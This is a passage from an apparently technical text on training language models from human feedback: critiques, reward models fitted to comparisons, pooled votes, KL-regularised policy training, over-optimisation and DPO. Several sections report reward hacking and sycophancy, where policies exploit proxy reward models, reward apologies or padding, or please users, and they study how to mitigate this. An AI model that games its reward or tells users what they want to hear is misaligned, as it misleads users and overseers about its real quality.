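where α sets the size of the step. Features that the push increased gain weight, and features that it reduced lose weight. The rule is closely related to the comparison loss. With a weighted-sum reward, a gradient step on that loss moves the weights in the same direction, but by less when the model already expected the corrected path to win.

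The rule can easily credit the wrong feature. Ngui and colleagues give the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Suppose the drag adds 0.20 metres to the arm's distance from the laptop, 0.25 to its distance from the edge and 0.10 to the length of its path. If all the weights start at zero and α is 1, the robot then puts more weight on distance from the edge than on distance from the laptop, and a little on longer paths. If somebody later moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the robot may avoid the edge by passing over the laptop.

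Bajcsy and colleagues later updated only the feature that had changed most. According to Ngui and colleagues, this reduced unintended learning. In this example, however, the feature that changed most is the distance from the edge, so the robot would learn nothing about the laptop. The result also depends on the units, because the path's length would change most if it were measured in centimetres.

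Ngui and colleagues propose having the robot repeat the same movement while the person edits the scene, for example by moving a laptop, until the robot's path is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and distance travelled don't change, so they can't explain the edit. People can also use scene edits to express preferences that have nothing to do with the robot's movement, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

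The researchers tested this on a simulated table where a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. When they corrected only the robot's path, none of their models could tell that the laptop was the problem, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. After edits that moved the laptop away from the cup, a model with hand-built measurements of the arm's position relative to each object learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two models that had to learn these relationships avoided too wide an area, and an earlier method couldn't connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the study shows what well-chosen edits can teach. They plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

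The shop's edit is ambiguous too. The editor may have written "30" because the policy page gives that number, or because the shop likes to quote short periods. The model could also learn to write "30 days" in every reply, even to customers whose headphones must be returned within 14. The shop could borrow the idea of editing the scene by leaving reply B alone and changing the policy page in the prompt to 60 days. If the editor then accepts the reply, the mismatch with the page was the only fault. Editing replies about products with different refund periods would also help, because no single number would fit them all.

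### Turning a critique into a loss

An editor who writes "the refund period is wrong, see the policy page" gives the reason directly. In the HelpSteer2-Preference test described earlier, training a reward model to write such reasons didn't help it choose the better reply. A critique can also train the assistant itself, but the developer must first turn it into something a loss can use.

In one approach, a person or a model reads the question, reply B and the critique, and writes a corrected reply. The developer then removes the critique and fine-tunes the assistant to produce the corrected reply from the question alone. The result can't be better than the corrected reply. A model told only that the period is wrong might change it to 45 days, and might also rewrite sentences that nobody criticised. Somebody has to check that the corrected reply fixes the fault and leaves the rest alone, or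 the assistant will be trained to repeat the new mistakes.

Another approach keeps the original reply and puts the critique *c* in the input:

$$L = -\sum_j \log \pi(y_j \mid x, c, y_{<j})$$

The model learns which replies go with which critiques, so even bad replies are useful training data. After training, the developer supplies the critique that a good reply would receive, such as "friendly, and the refund period is correct". This works only if the model has learned what the critique refers to. If most of the replies that annotators called "correct" were also short, the model may respond to "correct" by producing a short reply, whether or not it is accurate.

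The critique can also show which tokens to blame. Li and colleagues describe on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a reply and a teacher's probabilities provide a score for every token. A copy of the assistant that has read the critique can serve as the teacher, and the score for each token is then

$$w_j = \log \pi(y_j \mid x, c, y_{<j}) - \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Suppose the assistant gives "60" a probability of 0.5 without the critique and 0.02 with it. The score is −3.2, so training makes "60" less likely. If the probability of "Thanks" is 0.4 either way, its score is zero and training does not adjust it. Neither the annotators' votes nor the editor's demonstration could single out the faulty token and lower its probability in this way. But the scores depend on how the model interprets the critique. If a complaint about the refund period also lowers the probability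 the model gives to its correct statement about the receipt, training will make that statement less likely too. A vague critique such as "this is unhelpful" may slightly lower the probability of every token or have no clear effect.

### Labels on reasoning steps

Annotators can also locate a fault by marking each step of a worked solution as right or wrong. Lambert traces this idea through work on mathematics. In 2021, researchers introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and trained a model to predict after every token whether a solution was correct. Their labels came from the final answer alone, so every token in a solution got the same label. A 2022 paper compared such outcome reward models with process reward models, which score each step. The best-known work on human labels for steps is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023).

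If a solution has *K* steps, $z_k$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_k$ is the model's probability that step *k* is correct, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(z_k \log p_k + (1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\bigr)$$

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer who bought boots on 3 March asks for the last day she can return them. The assistant reasons that the shop allows 31 days and that 31 days after 3 March is 2 April. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out and the answer is right. Outcome labels mark every token as correct, while step labels mark both steps as wrong, so the model doesn't learn to rate bad reasoning as correct when it happens to reach the right answer.

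Labeling each step takes annotators longer than labeling final answers, and the guidelines have to cover cases that don't arise with final answers. For example, the assistant might start from a false premise but correctly calculate that 31 days after 3 March is 3 April. One annotator might mark that step as right because the arithmetic is right, while another might mark it as wrong because the premise is false. Much current training on mathematics and code avoids both problems by relying on programs that check final answers.

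Step-by-step scores are still common in robotics, where they have a different weakness: they can track progress through an attempt more closely than whether the task is fulfilled. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern even in the best of 27 scoring models they tested on 1,117 videos of real robots, although those models' final scores were good enough for choosing between complete attempts. Developers often test such models by checking that scores rise over the course of a successful demonstration, but any score that increases with time passes that test. Distinguishing progress from fulfilment requires examples in which the robot achieves the goal and then undoes it, such as putting a bowl on a plate and knocking it off again.

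## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply, but a comparison only ranks one reply above another. Developers fit a reward model to turn many comparisons into scores.

### From a choice to a loss

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which also suits ranking sports teams. It gives each item *i* a positive strength $s_i$, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

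$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A team of strength 3 therefore beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the developer sets $s = e^r$ and lets the network produce the score *r*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

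Let Δ be the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \nabla L = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,\bigl(\nabla r_{\text{chosen}} - \nabla r_{\text{rejected}}\bigr)$$

Each training step raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected one's. The gradient on each score has size σ(−Δ), where Δ is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's. This is the model's probability for the opposite choice. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen reply already leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2. A careless vote against an obviously better reply therefore has a strong effect.

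For the boots, let Δ be reply B's lead over reply A. Seven votes push it up and three push it down, so the average gradient is

$$-0.7\,\sigma(-\Delta) + 0.3\,\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta) - 0.7$$

The gradient is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.7, which means $e^\Delta$ = 0.7/0.3 and Δ = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If all ten annotators had chosen B, the gradient would never reach zero and training would widen the gap indefinitely. A small penalty on large scores prevents this. For example, adding 0.05 times the sum of the two squared scores to the loss stops the gap at about 2.1. Lambert reports that developers usually train a reward model on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

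### Comparing scores across prompts

If the developer adds 100 to the score of every reply to the refund question, B's lead is (r_B + 100) − (r_A + 100), which is still r_B − r_A, so the predicted votes, the loss and the gradient stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that any shift depending only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged.

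The votes therefore can't show whether a refund reply that scores 1.85 is better or worse than a poem that scores 3. A developer can safely use the scores to pick the best of several replies to one prompt. But a developer who applies a fixed cut-off across prompts, discarding every reply below 2, might lose all the good answers to one question and keep all the bad answers to another.

Comparing replies to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the formula doesn't require both replies to answer the same prompt. In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons selected better replies than models trained on same-prompt comparisons. Replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify.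 The benefit was largest when the replies to each prompt were alike, as random samples from one model often are. But an existing reward model supplied the labels in these experiments. It can easily score a reply about a refund against a poem, whereas people might not agree on what that comparison means.

### The network behind the score

A reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer added. The language model reads the prompt and one reply, and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at the final token. The linear layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score. During training, the same network scores the chosen and rejected replies, and the loss uses the difference between their scores.

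Sharing one network matters because the data are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of competing models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating a separate score for each. Preference datasets typically compare each reply once, so *N* replies give *N*/2 comparisons, but estimating *N* separate scores takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*. A network avoids this problem by calculating scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, such a network recovers the true differences between scores.

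The shared features also spread mistakes. The seven votes for reply B raise the scores of other warm replies, which the shop may want, but they may also raise the scores of other replies that promise 60 days.

### Ties, strong preferences and rankings

Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. The loss is then lowest when the scores are equal, but the model still can't predict how often people will declare a tie. A threshold τ solves this. The annotator picks B if a noisy impression of its lead exceeds τ, picks A if the impression is below −τ, and otherwise calls a tie:

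$$P(B) = \sigma(\Delta - \tau), \qquad P(A) = \sigma(-\Delta-\tau), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

With Δ = 0.85 and τ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.587 for B, 0.206 for A and 0.207 for a tie.

To account for how strongly annotators preferred one reply, Meta subtracted a margin *m* from the score gap Δ in Llama 2's reward model loss, giving −log σ(Δ − *m*). If an annotator rates the replies 5 and 2, the margin could be 3. When the chosen reply's score leads by 1, the gradient with respect to Δ then has magnitude 0.88, compared with 0.27 without the margin, so training keeps widening the gap. Using preference strength helped in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, but Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

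For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. In a ranking of nine, every reply appears in eight pairs, and spreading those pairs across the dataset made the reward model overfit. OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses, so a longer ranking didn't count for more. An alternative is to treat the ranking as a series of choices, which statisticians call the Plackett-Luce model. As of September 2026, Lambert sees no single best practice among these modifications.

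### Testing the assumptions

According to Sun and colleagues, a developer who uses the formula assumes that every reply has one fixed value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each reply's value and picks the reply with the higher total. The developer also assumes that the difference between the two biases, across annotators and pairs, follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927 that uses a normal distribution instead.

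When each reply has a single score, developers can predict the result of one comparison from two others and check it against the votes. If B beats A in 70% of votes and C beats B in 70%, the odds multiply, so C should beat A by (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is 84% of the votes. A very different result would mean that no single score per reply fits all three comparisons. For example, if three annotators rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best-fitting model scores all three equally, so it predicts an even split for each pair instead of the actual two to one.

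Inconsistency by one person does less damage if it is random, because the same formula follows when each annotator's impressions vary randomly from day to day. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists departures that are harder to reconcile with the formula: preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the developer frames the question, and can become circular when the choice is complex.

The assumption that annotators differ only by noise around a shared value has the clearest evidence against it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In a sample of disagreements from each dataset, length and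 level of detail played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the replies played a part in 14% and 24%. Most disagreements involved matters of taste or prompts with more than one reasonable reading, which suggests that much of the disagreement would persist if the same people voted again.

Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models gave new pairs that divided annotators about as large a score gap as new pairs with an agreed winner. This held whether the models were trained on majority votes or on all the votes, although training on all the votes should in principle give divisive pairs a small gap. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, gave an average gap of 1.57 to pairs with a clear agreed winner, 1.34 to pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 to agreed ties.

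Even if a reward model fits the comparisons perfectly, equal scores for two replies could mean either that all the annotators find them equally good or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

### What pooled votes measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model's scores represent when people differ in ways the data don't record. The paper calls the missing information hidden context, which could be an annotator's income, the day of the week or the instruction the annotator was following.

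Suppose annotators compare every pair of replies equally often, there are unlimited votes, and the model can assign any score to any reply. Setting the gradient to zero gives, for each reply *a*,

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The left side is the model's predicted total of wins for reply *a*, and the right side is the actual total. Since the left side increases with $r_a$, a reply with a higher total of wins must have a higher score. Ranking candidates by their average share of wins against the others is a voting rule called the Borda count, so the reward model applies this rule even if the developer didn't intend it.

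The Borda count can differ sharply from average utility, meaning the average of how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 51% of its users don't need the grant and gain 1 unit from a shorter reply that omits it. The other 49% lose 20 units because they never learn how to pay for college. The average effect of omitting the grant is

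$$0.51 \times 1 + 0.49 \times (-20) = -9.29$$

The shorter reply still wins 51% of the votes, so its score is higher by ln(51/49), or 0.04. Despite this small lead, a system that always picks the highest score will omit the grant every time. The votes would be the same if the loss were 2,000 units instead of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

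The reward model can also give the highest score to one reply when another has the highest average utility and wins a majority against every rival. Suppose 60% of annotators value replies X, Y and Z at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. X has the highest average utility, 6, and wins 60% of votes against each rival. But Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, for a total of 1.4, while X's total is 1.2. The fitted score puts Y ahead of X by about 0.3.

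The 60% could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's total to 0.8 and put X first. Annotators who know how developers use their votes therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Pooling isn't always harmful. If the hidden differences affect all replies independently and in the same way, the Borda count and average utility usually rank them in the same order. Average utility also has problems, since it requires a way to compare one person's units with another's and lets people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Ignoring the intensity of preferences gives some protection against the second problem.

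### Scores with a range

Instead of one score, a reward model can give each reply a distribution of scores to represent how much people differ over it. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, reply *a* gets an average $\mu_a$ and a spread $\tau_a$, and

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\tau_a^2+\tau_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *a*'s average is higher by 1, it wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this general approach.

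Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on comparisons from Anthropic. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, but the combined data given to the reward model didn't include which instruction applied. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher when the prompt was a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), and how often it scored the more helpful reply higher when the prompt was harmless.

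| Training data and scoring | Prefers the harmful reply | Identifies the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, near-worst score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution was useful only when the researchers judged replies by the bottom of the range, which penalises a reply that some annotators would reject. They tested the scores but didn't train an assistant on them. Zhang and colleagues later used distributions on real disagreements and found that this distinguished pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on better than standard reward models did. AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose by 0.16.

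### Keeping people's preferences apart

A developer who knows who cast each vote doesn't have to pool the votes in one reward model. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each teacher (source of comparisons). They train several policies, each with different weights on the teachers' rewards, and then let each person choose one. In one test with a simulated cheetah, one teacher's comparisons favored running fast and the other's favored saving energy.

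Policies trained on pooled votes made little progress in any of the four simulated environments. Policies trained on the average of the separately learned rewards did no better, so learning separate reward models wasn't enough when the system still combined them into one number. This comparison favours LEMUR because the researchers judged it by the best of its six policies for each teacher, while each alternative had only one policy. Compared with a method that also had six, LEMUR covered a clearly larger range of good trade-offs in one environment and a similar range in the other three. The teachers were programs, except in a small trial where the researchers themselves supplied 200 votes per teacher.

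Using separate rewards does not settle who sets the weights when everybody has to share one assistant. This is the subject of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. Its best-known result is Arrow's theorem of 1950, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. Replacing the Borda count with another rule therefore changes which cases turn out badly. Lambert co-wrote a 2024 paper arguing that social choice theory should guide how developers combine varied feedback. Developers who fit a single score to pooled votes are using a voting rule by default.

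### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds. A developer who generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the order of the scores. Any increasing transformation, such as doubling or cubing every score, leaves that order unchanged. The Bradley-Terry probabilities can therefore be wrong without affecting the choice, provided the order is right.

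A simpler method may be enough if the reward model only needs to put replies in the right order. Sun and colleagues labelled chosen replies as winners and rejected ones as losers, then trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label of each reply on its own. In more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, they used each reward model to pick the best of 500 replies. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Real preference data probably contain more errors than that, which would favour the classifier if people's errors resemble the simulated ones.

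This defence works better for selection than for reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues distinguish selecting candidates, which requires only their order, from training a policy, which optimises the scores themselves. Suppose three replies score 0, 1 and 2. A policy that produces the best reply half the time and the worst half the time averages 1, the same as a policy that always produces the middle one. If the scores are instead 0, 1 and 100, the order is the same, but the first policy averages 50 while the second still averages 1.

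The defence also does not answer the objection about pooled votes. Sun and colleagues assume that each reply has one true value and that annotators are more likely to identify the better of two replies when the difference in value is larger. In the Pell Grant case, most voters picked the reply with the lower average utility, so a model that reproduces their ranking perfectly still omits the grant.

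### Biases that pass into the score

Annotators can also share preferences that have little to do with quality. Lambert warns that subtle, systematic biases pass from the data into the model, and that over-optimisation then amplifies them. He cites research on reply length, prefixes (opening words) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

A bias can affect a reward model's scores only if the model can detect the bias's cause in the text. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second reply as much as if its score were about 0.13 higher. The reward model scores each reply separately, without information about its position, so it can't learn this preference. If the developer shuffles the order of the replies, the bias only adds noise to the votes.

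A reward model can learn annotators' preference for longer replies because its input includes the whole reply. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time when it has 100 extra words. To match that rate, the model must score the longer reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If it learns a constant bonus per word, 300 words of padding add 1.22, and the model predicts that the padded reply will win 77% of the votes against the same reply without padding, even if no annotator ever saw a reply that long.

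One remedy is to split the score into a part for quality and a part for length,

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \gamma\,\text{length}(y)$$

then fit both parts to the votes and use only *q* afterwards. In this example, γ would absorb the 0.41. But longer replies are often more complete, so γ may absorb some of the value of useful detail as well. The developer can reduce this problem by adding pairs in which one reply is a padded copy of the other. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work found annotators favouring longer replies overall, but their own results show that individuals often disagree about length. A uniform correction would therefore work against the people who wanted the detail.

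Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt. If opening the prompt with "I'm a pensioner" adds the same amount to both scores, the addition cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Those words matter only if they change the gap between the scores, for instance by giving a simplified reply an advantage it wouldn't otherwise have. A developer can test for this by changing only those words and scoring both replies again.

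Sycophancy is harder to correct, because agreeing with the customer is often right. Suppose the customer had written, "I've got 60 days to return these, haven't I?" An annotator who hasn't opened the policy page now has another reason to prefer reply B, because it agrees with the customer. Subtracting points for agreement would also penalise the correct reply to a customer who says 30 days. The shop would need pairs in which the customer's claim is sometimes true and sometimes false, labelled by annotators who had checked the policy.

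Careful human judgement can reveal biases that a reward model's score doesn't show. Liang and colleagues cite tests on a real robot in which learned reward models gave too high a reward to behaviour that was unsafe or only looked like the task. Human evaluators rejected this behaviour.

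## Training the model on preferences, through a reward score or directly

A reward model scores replies, but it doesn't change what the assistant writes. For that, the developer trains the policy, usually on an objective that combines the average score with the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

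The first term is the average score of the policy's replies to prompt *x*. The divergence in the second term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same replies, where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the reply. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference model. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model, and is unrelated to the β that measured an annotator's reliability in the choice formula.

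### The policy that maximises the objective

The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Both terms are averages over the policy's replies, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

The quantities π_ref·e^(r/β) don't add up to 1 over all possible replies. Dividing each by their total, Z(*x*), turns them into a probability distribution:

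$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective is then β log Z(*x*) minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Training can't change Z(*x*), so the objective is highest when the divergence is smallest. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*. This policy multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

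Suppose the shop's assistant can write only replies A and B, and the reference model writes each half the time. The ten votes gave B a lead of 0.85. The odds of B over A are then e^(0.85/β). When β is 1, the odds are 2.3 to 1, and the assistant writes B 70% of the time. When β is 0.1, they are about 4,900 to 1, and it writes B 99.98% of the time.

### How a split vote becomes near-certain behaviour

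At β = 1, the assistant writes B exactly as often as the annotators voted for it, but only because the reference model gave both responses equal probability. The objective does not reward matching the vote. Always writing B would give the highest average score, and only the penalty prevents the assistant from doing so.

With two equally likely replies, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, always writing B adds a penalty of at most 0.07 and raises the average score by 0.425, so the assistant nearly always writes it. At β = 1, the penalty would be 0.69, which outweighs the gain, so the best policy writes B only 70% of the time. A narrow majority produces a small score gap, which limits the shift toward the preferred reply, but a small enough β still makes the policy choose that reply almost every time. In the Pell Grant case, 51% of the votes gave the shorter reply a lead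 of 0.04, and with β at 0.01 the best policy would omit the grant 98% of the time.

The best policy also depends on the reference model. If the reference model wrote B only 1% of the time, the best policy would write B 2% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A reply with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its score. Because only the ratio r/β enters the formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The same β can therefore keep the policy close to the reference model with one reward model and let it move far away with another.

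### Learning from sampled replies

Developers can't simply compute π\* for a language model, because Z(*x*) is a sum over every possible reply, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Policy-gradient methods work with samples instead. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes that reply more probable if its reward is above a baseline *b* and less probable if it is below:

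$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad R = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters and α the step size. On average, these steps follow the gradient of *J*. The baseline makes individual steps vary less without changing their average direction.

At the start, the shop's assistant matches the reference model, so the penalty is zero, and the two replies have rewards of 0.85 and 0. A sensible baseline is their average, 0.425. If the assistant writes B, the update makes B more probable, and if it writes A, the update makes A less probable, which also raises B's probability. As B becomes more common, the penalty lowers its reward and raises A's. With β at 1, both rewards are about 0.51 once B's probability reaches 70%, and the updates no longer shift probability towards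 either reply.

The main methods differ in how they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average score, so it doesn't need a second network, as *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If four replies score 2.1, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7, the average is 1.3. GRPO divides each reply's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation of 0.52, which gives 1.53, 0.19, −0.57 and −1.14. The third reply becomes less probable even if it is adequate, because better replies in the group raised the average above its score.

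Both methods also limit how much the policy learns from one batch of samples. They compare each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the reply. Once a token in a good reply has become, say, 20% more probable, it stops contributing to the update.

Best-of-*n* selection is a simpler alternative that doesn't change the policy. The model writes *n* replies, and the developer shows the user the one with the highest score. If the shop's assistant writes A and B equally often, at least one of 12 replies will be B 99.98% of the time, which matches the effect of training with β at 0.1. The size of B's lead doesn't matter, because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores. When replies rarely repeat, selection moves the output away from the original policy by a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for 16 replies. The model has to write all *n*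 replies every time someone asks a question, unless the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected ones, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

### Over-optimisation

All of these methods favour replies with high scores, and a high score can come from real quality or from the reward model's mistakes. If quality and error are independent and vary equally from reply to reply, then on average half of the winning reply's lead is error. Selecting harder still improves quality in this case, but only by half as much as it raises the score. Quality falls when some feature raises the score and makes the reply worse. In the earlier example, a reward model had learned a bonus of about 1.22 for 300 words of padding. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the padded reply over the unpadded one by about 200,000.

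*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. As a remedy, the paper proposes a reward model that adapts as the policy changes and uses the policy's hidden states, which look different when the policy is exploiting a flaw.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of how optimising a policy against a reward model affects the true quality of its replies. They needed quality scores for very many replies, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. According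 to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed this over-optimisation, but each round helped less, and the same pattern has since appeared across training methods and model sizes.

The 2023 work found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data changes the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Using 8,192 replies to each of 128 test prompts, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* selection reached at any *n*. This peak grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 57.1% for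 a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0%), though tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root.

Their theory, which treats replies as random draws from a bell curve, gives a ceiling on the improvement:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all replies that could answer a given prompt. Even if every reply could answer every prompt (*p* = 1), the ceiling would be 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, a 37% increase from 500 times as much data. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the ceiling but still exposes the policy to the proxy's mistakes. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.69 more divergence.

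The pattern held when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, but they didn't test it with human judgements or by training a policy. More votes from annotators who skip the policy page wouldn't raise the shop's true quality.

Besides collecting more data, developers can train several reward models and trust a score less when the models disagree, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. This catches errors that vary between reward models, but not a bias they all learned from the same preference labels.

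### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can also fail even when it ranks replies perfectly. Suppose the shop's assistant nearly always writes one of two kinds of reply, which score 1.01 and 1.00, and almost never writes gibberish, which scores −1. The scores of its usual replies differ by only 0.01, so each policy-gradient step is tiny.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the spread of scores over the policy's own replies the reward variance. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound scales inversely with the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

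To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They made a copy of that reward model that ranked every pair correctly but scored the replies closer together, and they also trained five ordinary reward models. On pairs of the policy's own replies, the ordinary models chose correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but on a common scale their scores had a variance of 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the copy. The policy trained with the perfectly accurate copy gained true reward significantly more slowly than policies trained with the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, an ordinary reward model even worked better than the true reward.

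Accuracy still mattered. With longer training, the policies that learned from ordinary reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall. After one pass, the correlation with the improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance alone and 0.94 for variance averaged with accuracy, although these figures come from only a few reward models. Accuracy also depended on which replies the researchers used to measure it. The reward model trained entirely on other models' replies was the most accurate of the five on such replies (76%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (59%).

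A high position on a benchmark of reward models is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a particular assistant well. In a further test of four public reward models, the best one to train with depended on the language model. Best-of-*n* selection doesn't have this problem, because a perfectly accurate ranking always puts the best response first, however close the scores are.

### Direct preference optimisation

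In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train the policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the formula for π\* in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{Z(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

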